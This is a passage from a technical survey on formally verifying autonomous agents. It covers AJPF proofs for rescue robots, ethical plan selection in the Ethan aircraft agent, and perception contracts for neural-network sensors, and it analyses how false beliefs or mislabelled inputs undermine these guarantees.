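Suppose the human is in the centre square, (1,1), and the robot searches row by row. The sensor correctly reports nothing in the first four squares, and the robot records each one as empty. In (1,1) the sensor misses the human, so the robot does not believe `human`, records `empty(1,1)` and moves on. That square no longer counts as unchecked, so the robot will not return to it. It searches the last four squares, infers `area_empty` and records `leave`.

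This run satisfies the exit property, because the robot believes the area is empty when it believes it can leave. It also satisfies the coverage property, because the robot never believed that it saw a human and, for each of the nine squares, believed at some point that it was there. The robot has still abandoned the human, although eight of its nine readings were correct.

If the human is in (2,2) but the sensor reports `human` in the empty square (0,0), the robot records `found`, sends `human(0,0)` to the lifting robot and records `leave`, with eight squares unsearched. The exit property is true because the robot believes `found`. The coverage property is also true, because it applies only to robots that never believe they see a human and so places no requirement on this run.

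The error then spreads to the lifting robot. In the version of its program that Dennis and colleagues print, the lifter believes the message, goes to (0,0) and lifts rubble until its own sensors report that the square is clear. It then performs the action `lift(human)`, records that it has the human, and concludes that the human is free. No plan checks whether it has picked anyone up. Both robots have finished, but the human is still under the rubble in (2,2).

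Dennis and colleagues proved that if the lifter robot always receives the searcher robot's messages, then whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free. The property relates only the robots' beliefs, so a false alarm triggers it just as a real sighting does, and the lifter's belief can satisfy it even if that belief is false. The proof is a good example of assume-guarantee reasoning. AJPF checked each robot separately, using 80 states and 25 seconds in total, and a logical deduction combined the results with the assumption about messages. Checking the combined property directly took 254 states and 78 seconds. Neither approach modelled an actual survivor.

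In this program, a false alarm is as bad for the human as a miss, because the robot stops searching after its first sighting. Designers often treat false alarms as less serious because they seem only to waste effort. If the searcher went on to the other squares, a false alarm would just send the lifter on a wasted journey, while a miss would still be fatal.

### Why the human has to stay still

The assumption that the human does not move is needed even when the sensor and motors work correctly. Suppose the robot searches (0,0), finds it empty and moves to (0,1), and the human then crawls from (1,0) into (0,0). The robot searches the other squares and leaves without finding the human. The sensor made no mistake, because the robot and the human were never in the same square, and the robot was always where it believed it was. Dennis and colleagues note that without this assumption one cannot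 prove that the two are ever in the same place at the same time.

The error arose because the belief `empty(0,0)` was true when the robot recorded it but became false later. The no-misses claim covers only what the sensor reports about the robot's current square, not the robot's memory of other squares. The core can therefore hold false beliefs even when the input component meets its contract, if the world changes and the core does not check again.

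The assumption that the human stays still is what Zave and Jackson call a domain assumption. It is plausible for someone pinned under a collapsed building, but not for someone who can crawl or for a rescue worker walking across the site. Because the assumption is written into the theorem, a rescue team can check it against the site before relying on the robot.

A weaker assumption is enough, namely that the human may move but never into a square the robot has already recorded as empty. At the start, the robot believes no square is empty. It records a square as empty only if it is in that square and does not believe `human`, and because there are no misses, the human is somewhere else at that moment. The human never enters a recorded square, so the human is always in a square that the robot has not yet recorded. If the robot never saw the human, it would eventually record all nine squares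 as empty, leaving no square the human could be in. Instead of the coverage property, this proof needs the fact that a robot which never sees a human eventually records every square as empty. AJPF could check that fact in the same way.

The journal version of the paper also specifies that the grid contains at most one human. If there were two, the robot would report the first one it found and leave.

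### What later work does about uncertain beliefs

In the satellite example, Dennis and colleagues state their assumptions as conditions in the theorem. They assume that the agent receives a plan when it asks for one, and that if it carries out a plan for reaching a position, it eventually believes it has arrived. From these they prove that the agent eventually believes it is holding its place in the formation. To conclude that the satellite really is in place, they need only one direction of a sensor assumption, which is that if the agent believes it is in the middle position, it is. They don't need the converse, because the assumption about arrival already guarantees that the agent will come to believe it is there.

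An assumption about an agent's beliefs can easily hold whether or not those beliefs are true. Another of the satellite assumptions is that the agent eventually stops believing a thruster is broken after switching the thruster's fuel line. The abstraction engine withdraws `broken(T)` without a new measurement, so the assumption holds even if the second line has also ruptured. An engineer can therefore prove the assumption from the engine's code without showing that the thruster works.

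The satellites also rely on each other's messages. AJPF proved that a satellite reports that it is holding its position only if it believes it is. A satellite with a faulty position sensor can satisfy this property and still mislead the leader. Dennis and colleagues say they did not consider corrupted messages, unknown agents or malicious agents that send conflicting reports.

They acknowledge that no one is likely to guarantee that sensor data are always correct, and the 2013 preprint proposes probabilities as the next step. Its example of a desirable theorem, with numbers chosen only for illustration, assumes that sensor data and actions are each reliable 98% of the time and concludes that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe that it is in a bad state. If each assumption fails 2% of the time, at least one could fail in up to 4% of cases, so the agent would have to cope with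 some of the errors to reach 97%. The conclusion is also still about what the agent believes, rather than the state it is actually in.

For the rescue robot, such an analysis could give a better guarantee than adding up error rates, and could identify which errors cause most failures. Suppose the sensor is wrong on 2% of readings, in either direction and independently, and that the robot takes one reading per square and moves perfectly. If the human is in the kth square the robot searches, the robot finds the human only if the first k readings are all correct, which has probability 0.98ᵏ. If the human is equally likely to be in any of the nine squares, the robot succeeds with probability about 90.5%. Adding up the error rates for nine readings would guarantee only 82%, because it ignores the fact that the robot stops at the first sighting. About four in five failures are false alarms, because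 the robot searches four empty squares on average before it reaches the human and can miss the human in only one.

Dennis and colleagues began to link AJPF to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to automate this kind of calculation. The journal version reports that they had used AJPF's **P** operator to reason about unreliable sensors. **P** p means that p is true in the environment, which may be simulated, so a formula can compare the agent's beliefs with what is true there. The result still depends on the error rates the engineer enters and on how closely the simulated environment resembles the real one.

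More recent BDI work still states its properties largely in terms of beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues (2022) give the example of checking that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. The verified agent in *Safe-ROS* (2025) likewise reacts to its belief `too_close`, not to the distance itself. A more detailed model of sensor errors would also worsen the state space explosion that Xu, Rivière and colleagues still reported in 2026.

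Another approach is to make a false belief visible to a person. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a rover in a nuclear waste store that abandons its route to a waypoint because it believes an obstacle is in the way. If the operator asks why, the rover reports the belief and the safety rule it followed, and it could also show an image of the supposed obstacle. An operator could catch a false alarm this way because the change of route gives them a reason to ask. If the sensor misses a real obstacle, the rover keeps to its planned route, and the operator has no reason to ask before a collision.

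## What does a proof of ethical choice guarantee if the plans are mislabelled?

The rescue robot had beliefs about where things were, but some verified agents also have beliefs about what would be wrong, such as "this route endangers nobody". If such a belief is false, the agent can follow its ethical rules exactly and still harm someone. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) built an agent that clearly illustrates this problem. It controls an unmanned aircraft and runs on Ethan, their extension of the Gwendolen language.

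### How Ethan chooses the least bad plan

In normal operation, an Ethan agent uses plans written by its programmers. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical and obey the Rules of the Air, the traffic law for aircraft. If no plan applies, or every applicable plan has failed, the agent asks an outside planner for new ones. It sends the planner its goal and the ethical concerns that matter in the current phase of flight, such as "do not collide with people". The planner returns several plans and labels each one with the concerns it might violate.

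The agent then applies its *ethical policy*, which ranks the concerns by how wrong it is to violate them, and carries out the least bad plan. The planner has no access to the policy, because Dennis and colleagues wanted the agent to be able to keep it private. The planner therefore cannot predict which of its labels will determine the choice.

Each label is an input predicate, and the planner is an input component. Labels are strictly yes or no, so the policy does not account for how likely a collision is or how many people it would hurt.

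Dennis's later slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, explain how the agent compares two plans. It ignores any concern that both plans violate, then compares the gravest remaining concern that each plan violates. The plan that violates the graver concern is worse. If the two concerns are equally grave, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

### The brake failure

In one scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the area to the right. The policy ranks four concerns, from the least serious to violate to the most serious: damage to the agent's own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2), collision with people (3) and collision with a manned aircraft (4). The planner offers three routes:

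| Route | Label | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, people | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 |

Both turns risk damaging the agent's own aircraft, so the choice between them depends on comparing damage to the runway lights (2) with harm to a person (3). Going straight on is worse than either turn. The agent therefore turns left.

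The 2013 paper contains two slips. As printed, the first condition in its definition of the plan order requires a plan to violate a concern graver than every concern that the same plan violates, which is impossible. The comparison should presumably be with the other plan, as in Dennis's slides. The program listing for the brake failure also numbers the concerns in the opposite direction from the text, with the manned aircraft at 1 and the agent's own aircraft at 4. An agent that applied the text's rule to those numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. The policy is an input too, and a proof that the agent obeys it would be just as valid if the ranking were reversed.

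### What the model checker verified

Dennis and colleagues ran AJPF on a different scenario, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. If the right turn fails, the planner offers three alternatives. A left turn breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2). A return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing risks that collision as well as hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaking a low-flying rule (rank 2).

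To state properties about ethics, they had the agent record its labels as beliefs. The belief `concern(c)` means that the label of the chosen plan includes concern c. The belief `others_violate(L)` means that the label of every untried plan includes at least one concern from the list L. One of the four properties they proved was

□(**B** concern(ground) → **B** others_violate(ground, aircraft)).

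This property means that if the chosen plan risks hitting objects on the ground, then every untried plan risks either that or a collision with an aircraft. The other three properties have the same form but cover the other concerns. AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that any plan could succeed or fail. It explored 54 states for each property and took at most 25 seconds.

These four properties do not quite establish that the agent picks the best plan. Suppose the agent chose the emergency landing over the return to base after the left turn failed. The landing is worse because it carries the same risk of colliding with an aircraft, plus two other risks. All four properties would still hold, since the return to base also violates the most serious concern on the list. Dennis and colleagues say further properties of the same kind can rule out such choices. Dennis's slides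 describe a more general check on the aircraft, in which the plans had no names, AJPF tried every combination of violated concerns, and the agent always selected the least unethical plan.

According to the 2013 abstract, the agent behaves unethically only when it has no more ethical option. The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), qualifies this by saying that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Summaries by other researchers often omit this qualification. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the result as a proof that an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a specified policy, and Luckcuck describes it as a check that the system chooses the least-worst option. Neither mentions that the agent relies on each plan's labels to identify what is bad about it.

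### One wrong label

Suppose that in the brake-failure scenario the planner fails to detect the staff member and omits "people" from the label of the right-hand route. That route now carries only rank 1, while the left-hand route still carries ranks 1 and 2, so the agent turns right, towards the staff member.

Every property of the kind AJPF verified still holds. The chosen plan violates one recorded concern, damage to the agent's own aircraft, and the other two routes violate that concern or a more serious one. The properties about the other three concerns are vacuously true, because the agent does not believe its plan violates them. The more general check also holds, because it covered this combination of labels.

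The planner can make twelve single mistakes here, by wrongly adding or omitting one of the four concerns on one of the three routes. Eight of them leave the agent turning left. The other four change its choice:

| Planner's mistake | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Omits "people" from the right-hand route | Turns right, towards the staff member |
| Adds "people" to the left-hand route | Turns right, towards the staff member |
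| Adds "manned aircraft" to the left-hand route | Turns right, towards the staff member |
| Omits "manned aircraft" from the route straight on | Continues towards the manned aircraft |

Two of the four mistakes are false alarms. A false alarm only kept the cruise-control car slow, but it can cause harm when an agent ranks its options, because wrongly marking down one plan favours the others. Even a planner that cautiously added "people" to all three routes would cause the accident. Both turns would then carry the same concern, so the runway lights would count against the left and the agent would turn right.

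Because the agent can tolerate the other eight mistakes, the proof only has to assume that the plan ranked best by its labels also ranks best by its real risks, not that every label is correct. An engineer could use AJPF to find the mistakes that break this assumption. The substitute environment would hold two sets of labels, one true and one reported to the agent, and vary them separately. AJPF would then check that the chosen plan is the least bad according to the true labels. This check would fail, and each counterexample would be a mistake that the planner's contract has to exclude.

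### A false report of brake failure

The labels can also be correct while the belief that prompted the request is false. Suppose the brakes work but a sensor reports that they have failed. The agent's ordinary plans require the belief that all is well, so they become unavailable. The agent asks for emergency routes, receives the same three as before and turns left, damaging itself and the runway lights. That was the least bad of the three routes. Because the brakes worked, the agent could have stopped, but the planner did not include that option, and the properties only concern how the chosen plan compares with the agent's other plans.

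The opposite error is also possible. The program infers that all is well when the agent has no belief that the brakes have failed. If the sensor misses a real failure, the agent requests a normal take-off route, and the ethical ranking does not affect what happens next.

A persistent false report can make the agent try every plan on its list. If the collision sensor in the intruder scenario keeps reporting an aircraft that has gone, the agent turns right, then turns left, then returns to base, and then attempts an emergency landing. At each step it chooses the least bad plan it has not yet tried. AJPF's search included runs in which every plan failed, so the proof covers this sequence.

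The Ethan experiments provide no evidence of how often a real planner would make such mistakes, because Dennis and colleagues did not build one. They hard-coded a stand-in for each scenario, and the labels were right because the programmers had also written the scene. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed working systems and found similar gaps in other projects, whose case studies either gathered evidence by very simple means or used an "oracle" that supplied the facts in a suitable form. One of these systems was Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which vetoes the use of lethal force by an autonomous weapon when it would break the laws of war. Arkin's team said their research relied on a major assumption that the weapon could identify its targets accurately, and their case studies provided that information in advance.

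### Robots that predict consequences

A robot can also work out the labels itself by simulating its actions before it takes one. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a *consequence engine* that simulates every available action and records the predicted outcome for each person and robot. The engine keeps the actions that are best for the humans, and from those, the ones that are best for the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

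To check the engine alone, they gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in a hole, the robot in a hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. This gave 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four actions, and AJPF explored them all. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

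If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will walk past the hole, every action looks equally safe for that person. The robot then takes the action that suits its own goal, and the person falls in. The theorem still holds, but Dennis and colleagues accept that the simulator's capabilities limit the performance of any system that uses such an engine.

They also tested the engine in a simulated 5×5 grid with a hole in the centre, one robot and two people who might walk towards the hole. One person never fell in, and the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. The cause was the robot's first move, not the simulator. The robot always went to a far corner, which put the hole between it and the second person. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can move the robot into a position where every remaining action is bad and then correctly choose the least bad one.

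Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), applied the method to physical robots. One humanoid robot played a human walking across an arena, and another tried to keep it away from a dangerous object. The second robot's simulation assumed that the human walks in a straight line, is heading for the object closest to that line and does not know which objects are dangerous. AJPF checked the decision module against every possible result of comparing the candidate tasks, so the check did not depend on any of those assumptions being true.

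Two features of the design reduce the harm from a wrong prediction. The robot treated the human as too close to danger at 1.5 metres, although the danger zone extended only 1 metre. Bremner and colleagues chose the wider distance partly to allow for errors in the simulation. The robot also reassessed the situation about once a second and walked twice as fast as the human, so it had a chance to correct a wrong guess about where the human was going. Neither feature would help if someone had marked the dangerous object as safe. The experimenters labelled the objects by hand, and each new simulation would repeat the mistake.

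### Which properties should an ethical reasoner have?

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, divide the properties they have found worth proving into two groups. The first group establishes that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always takes the option the theory ranks as least bad. The second tests whether the theory and its rules were the right ones, by checking the agent's choices in scenarios where people agree on the answer.

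They argue for scenario tests with an example from their own work, a smart home that controls its lights and can evacuate its residents. It followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. During a fire at night, the residents could get out only if the lights were on to let them see. The lights were therefore a bad means to a good end, so the system ruled out evacuation.

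The house's beliefs were true and its program was correct. Dennis and Fisher doubt that people approving its values would have spotted the problem. A scenario test can find it, because the test requires evacuation whenever there is a fire. The system's designers could not agree on a fix, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on.

Neither group of properties tests the labels. In the scenario test for the unmanned aircraft, for example, the aircraft has up to four places to make an emergency landing, including a public road and an empty field. AJPF tried every combination of available places and checked that the aircraft lands on the road only if it has no empty field to land in. If the planner labels a field as empty when people are standing in it, the aircraft lands among them and still passes the check.

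False facts can also change the values an agent applies. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), describe a home whose values change with the time of day. Switching off a light is worth 1 at any time. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when the residents are asleep. If the home mistakes evening for night, it scores switching off the light at 1 instead of −9 and leaves the residents in the dark. Dennis and colleagues assume that something outside the agent assembles the facts from which the agent infers its context. In Ethan, the phase of flight similarly determines which concerns apply and how they rank.

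One could at least test a label such as "risks a collision with people" by looking at where the people are. Other moral facts are harder to check. Dennis and Fisher noted in 2018 that simulation is no use for establishing risks to a person's free will and autonomy, and is unlikely to be enough for judging how private information should flow among family members and health workers.

### Is it still an ethical choice?

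Suppose the planner omits the staff member and the aircraft hits them. One view is that the agent still chose ethically, because people judge a choice by what the chooser knew. If a pharmacy mislabels a bottle and a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the nurse has caused harm but has not acted wrongly. Calling the act unethical would treat the nurse like someone who knew what was in the bottle. Bremner and colleagues take this view of agents. They accept that no proof can guarantee correct behaviour every time in an unpredictable world, but hold that a proof can show that an agent acts "for the right reasons". On this view the proof is valuable because it rules out an agent that knows about the staff member and turns right anyway to save the runway lights.

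The opposing view is that the agent chose wrongly, because its policy forbids colliding with people rather than choosing a plan whose label mentions people. The agent broke that policy when a less harmful route was available. The comparison with the nurse is also weaker than it looks, since people excuse the nurse only if the nurse took reasonable care, for example by noticing that the tablets looked wrong, whereas Ethan's verified core accepts every label it receives. It is also unclear whether the agent has reasons in the sense that matters, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that judging a machine by its motives requires attributing mental states to it.

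The disagreement is largely about whether finding out the facts is part of acting ethically. If it is not, the verified core has done everything ethics requires, but if it is, much of the ethical work happens in the planner, which the proof does not cover. The second position is more convincing for Dennis and colleagues' purpose, which was to provide evidence to help regulators certify unmanned aircraft. A regulator deciding whether an aircraft may share an airfield with ground staff needs to know whether it will hit them, regardless of who would be responsible. Dennis's slides list "situational awareness", meaning getting the information needed to start ethical reasoning, among the field's open questions.

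## How is a contract for a perception component written?

The unmanned aircraft took the wrong route after any of four labelling mistakes by its planner, so a contract for the planner would have to rule those mistakes out. An engineer writing one has to specify which outputs are acceptable in which circumstances. This is easy for the satellite's pressure gauge, because the input is a number and the contract can guarantee `broken(x)` whenever the reading is below 1. It is much harder when the input is a camera image.

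### Leaving the image out of the contract

An image is a grid of up to millions of numbers, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the grids that show a pedestrian. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The condition on the output is a simple inequality, but they judged it practically impossible to express "the road bends strongly to the right" as constraints on pixels.

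They solved this by training a second network to recognise right-hand bends from the activity in the first network's last layers, then proving the claim for all such activity that the second network classified as a right-hand bend. This showed that the Audi network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, but they could not show that it never suggests going straight.

The proof assumes that the second network is right about every image and that the activity stays within the range seen in training. A monitor has to check that the activity stays in this range. If a fraction γ of images show a bend that the second network misses, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. For some conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the second network did little better than chance. The method replaces the missing formula with another learned component, which needs its own contract.

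Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, avoid describing the image at all. They point out that a lane is difficult to define in terms of pixel brightness, but a requirement to stay in the lane is easy to define in terms of the car's position. They treat the camera and the network as a single component whose input is the state of the world:

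- x is the true state, such as the car's position in its lane.
- e is the environment, such as the lighting and the road surface.
- h(x, e) is the output that the component gives.
- c(x) is the correct output.

If a car is 0.5 metres to the right of the lane's centre, c(x) is 0.5. If the network outputs 0.7 at dusk, h(x, e) is 0.7. An engineer can then write a contract that limits the difference between the two values without describing pixels. To test the contract, the engineer has to know the true state for every test image. Hsieh and colleagues got the true states from a simulator, and suggest using a more accurate sensor, such as GPS, for real vehicles.

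### Four forms of promise

The cruise-control agent's `safe` predicate can illustrate the main forms of contract.

| Form | Formula, for every x and e in the contract's range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | h(x, e) = c(x) | The component supplies `safe` if and only if the gap is safe |
| One-sided promise | If h(x, e) is true, c(x) is true | If the component supplies `safe`, the gap is safe |
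| State-dependent error bound | ‖h(x, e) − c(x)‖ ≤ r(x) | The estimated gap is within 10% of the true gap |
| Probability of error | P(h(x, e) = y) = α(x, y), as e varies | When the gap is unsafe, the component supplies `safe` 0.1% of the time |

The strongest form of contract requires exact agreement, and a single misread image violates it. The rescue robot's correct_sensors assumption has this form, as does Cheng and colleagues' assumption about their second network.

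A guarantee that rules out only false positives or only false negatives is easier to meet than one that rules out both, but which one is needed depends on the verified agent. The cruise-control agent needs a component that never reports `safe` falsely, and the rescue robot needs one that never misses a detection. A component can also meet a one-sided guarantee without being useful. For example, a camera that never reports `safe` satisfies the cruise-control contract, but the car never accelerates.

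A designer can turn a numerical error bound into a one-sided promise about a predicate. Suppose a car needs a gap of 30 metres and the estimate is always within 10% of the true gap. The component should then supply `safe` only when the estimate is at least 33 metres. The estimate is at most 1.1 times the true gap, so an estimate of at least 33 metres means the true gap is at least 30 metres.

This calculation goes from an output to the true states that could have produced it. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn such a mapping from data. For each output, their *inverse perception contract* gives a set that contains the true value with high probability. This direction suits a verified core, which receives the output but depends on the true value. The core's designer can require the gap to be safe for every value in the set before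 the component supplies `safe`.

For the probabilistic form, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, run the network on images with known true states. The fraction of each state's images that lead to each output gives α(x, y). Combining these probabilities with the controller and the vehicle's movement produces a Markov chain, a model with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The PRISM model checker can then calculate the probability that the whole system reaches an error.

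The counts depend heavily on the conditions. TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, got the heading right for 91.25% of bright images but 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both would give about 73%, which describes neither condition, so Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each. Their model draws a new error at every step, so it would not fit a smear on the lens that causes the same mistake in a hundred consecutive images, even if the error rate were correct.

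A contract can also combine an error bound with a probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which takes a component's past errors and sets a bound that covers a new error with a chosen probability.

### The two conditions of a perception contract

Hsieh and colleagues express a contract as a function M that maps each true state x to the set M(x) of outputs the component may return. The first three forms in the table fit this pattern. For the one-sided promise about `safe`, M(x) contains only "false" when the gap is unsafe, and both "true" and "false" when the gap is safe.

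Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, introduced the name *perception contract* for this kind of specification. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- *Conformance*: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x and environment e that the contract covers.
- *Correctness*: the whole system meets its safety requirement even if the component may return any output in M(x) whenever the state is x.

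If correctness and conformance hold, the real system is safe. Conformance means the real component always returns an output in M(x), so the correctness condition covers every run of the real system. This is the basic assume-guarantee rule with M as the assumption. Correctness is the first premise, and conformance discharges M. Astorga and colleagues note that engineers can prove correctness with established methods but can only test conformance, because no formal specification links images to true states.

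Making M(x) larger makes it easier for the network to conform but harder for the system to be safe. Any network conforms if M(x) contains every possible output, but the system is then unlikely to be safe. If M(x) contains only the correct output, the system is safe as long as the controller works with perfect perception, but no real network is likely to conform.

Writing the contract also seems circular, because it has to cover every state the system can reach, and those states depend on what the network does. Li and colleagues begin with a crude overestimate of the reachable states and use the contract to prove a much stronger requirement.

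A simplified car shows how much error a contract can allow. The car's true distance from the centre of its lane is y metres, positive to the right, and the network reports z. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the reported distance, so its new position is y − z/2. The car must stay within 1 metre of the centre. With perfect perception the distance halves at each step, so the car is safe. With errors, the car stays within bounds if

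−1 ≤ y − z/2 ≤ 1, which means 2y − 2 ≤ z ≤ 2y + 2.

The largest error that is safe in both directions is therefore 2 − |y|. The last column of the table shows the result of a stricter requirement, that the car must never move further from the centre.

| True position | Safe outputs | Permitted error, staying within 1 m | Permitted error, never moving further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | −2 to 2 | 2 m | 0 m |
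| 0.5 m right | −1 to 3 | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 m right | 0 to 4 | 1 m | 1 m |

Suppose the network's errors in daylight never exceed 0.3 metres. The contract "z is within 0.3 metres of y" then meets both conditions. At dusk, the network reports every position 1.2 metres too far left. When the car is at the centre, this error moves it to 0.6 metres, which is still safe. The next step takes it to 0.9 metres, where the permitted error is only 1.1 metres, so the step after that takes it to 1.05 metres, out of bounds. Astorga and colleagues describe the same pattern for real lane keeping, where a contract can tolerate more error in the middle of the lane than at its edge.

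Hsieh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated electric car that used a network called LaneNet to find the lane. They considered positions within 1.2 metres of the centre and headings within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and divided this space into cells, up to 160 of them. For each cell, they built the set M(x) in two steps:

1. They used at least 300 images to fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical output from the correct one. This gives the centre of the set and allows for consistent bias.
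2. A solver found the distance from that centre to the nearest output that would break the safety requirement, using the worst state in the cell. The radius of the set is just below this distance.

They then used CBMC, a model checker for C programs, to verify the controller's code with M in place of the network.

Hsieh and colleagues required that a combined measure of distance and heading error not increase at any step, which resembles the requirement in the last column of the table. The radius shrank towards zero when the car was centred and aligned, and most of the network's outputs there fell outside the set. They consider this a minor problem because the car is safest in those states. The failure came from the requirement they chose to prove, and a less strict one might have allowed for the network's errors, as in the simplified car. In several cells of the finest division, over 90%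 of test outputs fell inside the set.

A circular set can be stricter than safety requires. When the simplified car is 1 metre to the right, the safe outputs run from 0 to 4, but a set centred on the correct output of 1 can extend only from 0 to 2. Astorga and colleagues instead learn a logical formula that can describe irregular shapes. Their learner proposes a formula that includes all sampled pairs of true state and estimate. A verification engine then searches for a pair that the formula permits but that would make the system unsafe, and returns any it finds to the learner as a counterexample.

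### Working backwards from what the system needs

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the contract, which they call the weakest assumption, without using the perception network. In their example, a taxiing aircraft relies on that network, TaxiNet, to report its distance from the taxiway's centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

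They simplified the aircraft's state to three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (pointing left, straight and right). The network therefore has nine possible outputs, and the controller responds to each with one of three commands: go straight, turn left or turn right. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft's movement with an error state that the model enters when the aircraft breaks either limit. Allow the network's outputs to take any value.
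2. Work backwards from the error state, and mark as errors all states from which the system can reach it through moves that the network does not control.
3. Merge states that the network's inputs and outputs cannot tell apart. If any of the merged states is an error, treat the merged state as an error.
4. Add an unrestricted state for sequences that the controller and aircraft can never produce, so that the assumption does not restrict them.
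5. Delete the error states. The sequences that remain make up the assumption.

The assumption can refer to both true states and outputs, or to outputs alone. A monitor on the aircraft can only check the second kind, because it does not have access to the true state. The second kind is at least as strict as the first, and for some systems it is so strict that no sequence of outputs would satisfy it.

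Suppose the aircraft is centred and straight, but the network reports that it is pointing left. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to the right-hand position, pointing right. The assumption permits this mistake because the aircraft is still on the taxiway. From there, going straight would take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the heading limit. Only a left turn is safe, and three of the nine outputs produce one:

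- right, pointing right (the correct output)
- right, straight
- centre, pointing right

Păsăreanu and colleagues use a second algorithm to turn each such case into a *local specification*. For example, if the true state is "right, pointing right", the output must be one of three allowed values. A network that satisfies all the local specifications also satisfies the weakest assumption. Engineers can check these specifications on individual labelled images, without needing sequences of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the specifications to help set requirements for the network.

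A perception component can meet its contract much more often than it gives the exactly correct output. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images. By their error rates, when the aircraft is "right, pointing right", the network gives the exactly correct output only 31% of the time but one of the three acceptable outputs 74% of the time. The other 26% of outputs would make the aircraft break a limit if nothing intervened. An accuracy test would also count many harmless mistakes as failures.

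The run-time monitor checks each output before the controller acts on it and aborts if the assumption does not permit that output. The monitor has seven states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. When Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the position into 101 intervals, giving 303 possible outputs, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. Generating the assumption took 82 seconds.

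A monitor that receives only the network's outputs can check them because the aircraft starts in a known state and each command has exactly one result in the model. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach, so the monitor tracks the aircraft through its commands. If a gust pushed the real aircraft sideways, the monitor would be tracking the wrong position and could approve an unsafe output. The guarantee therefore depends on the model of the aircraft's movement, but not on the network.

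Păsăreanu and colleagues used the measured error rates to confirm with PRISM that the monitored model never breaks either limit. They also found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although it rises more slowly for a more accurate network. An abort ends the run in the model, but a real aircraft would need a safe way to stop or to hand control to a pilot.

### When the network cannot do what the system needs

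Li and colleagues build the whole set M(x) from the network's outputs and then check whether the system is safe. Hsieh and colleagues use the outputs only to position the set, and let the safety requirement determine its size. The methods respond differently to the simplified car's 1.2-metre error at dusk:

| Method | Starting point | Response to the error at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | The network's outputs and the safety requirement | Outputs near the edge fall outside the set, and tests show which positions are affected |
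| Li and colleagues | The network's outputs | The correctness check fails, so the algorithm narrows the range of lighting in the contract or finds a counterexample |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | The controller and the car's movement | The monitor rejects the third output, before the car leaves its bounds |
| Watson and colleagues | The network's error rates | The model gives the probability that the car leaves its bounds at dusk |

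An assumption derived from the system alone doesn't depend on the network, so it stays valid when engineers retrain the network, but it also doesn't show whether any available network can satisfy it. Păsăreanu and colleagues criticise Hsieh and colleagues' method for measuring only how close the real network is to the contract, which gives no strong guarantee about the system. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) makes a similar criticism. But the stronger guarantee of Păsăreanu and colleagues comes from the monitor, which avoids unsafe behaviour by aborting.

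Watson and colleagues object to contracts more generally, because a contract can ensure safety when the network meets it but does not measure how safe the system is when the network violates it. Their probabilities do measure this, but they estimate risk only for the conditions in the data, so they cannot show that the system is always safe.

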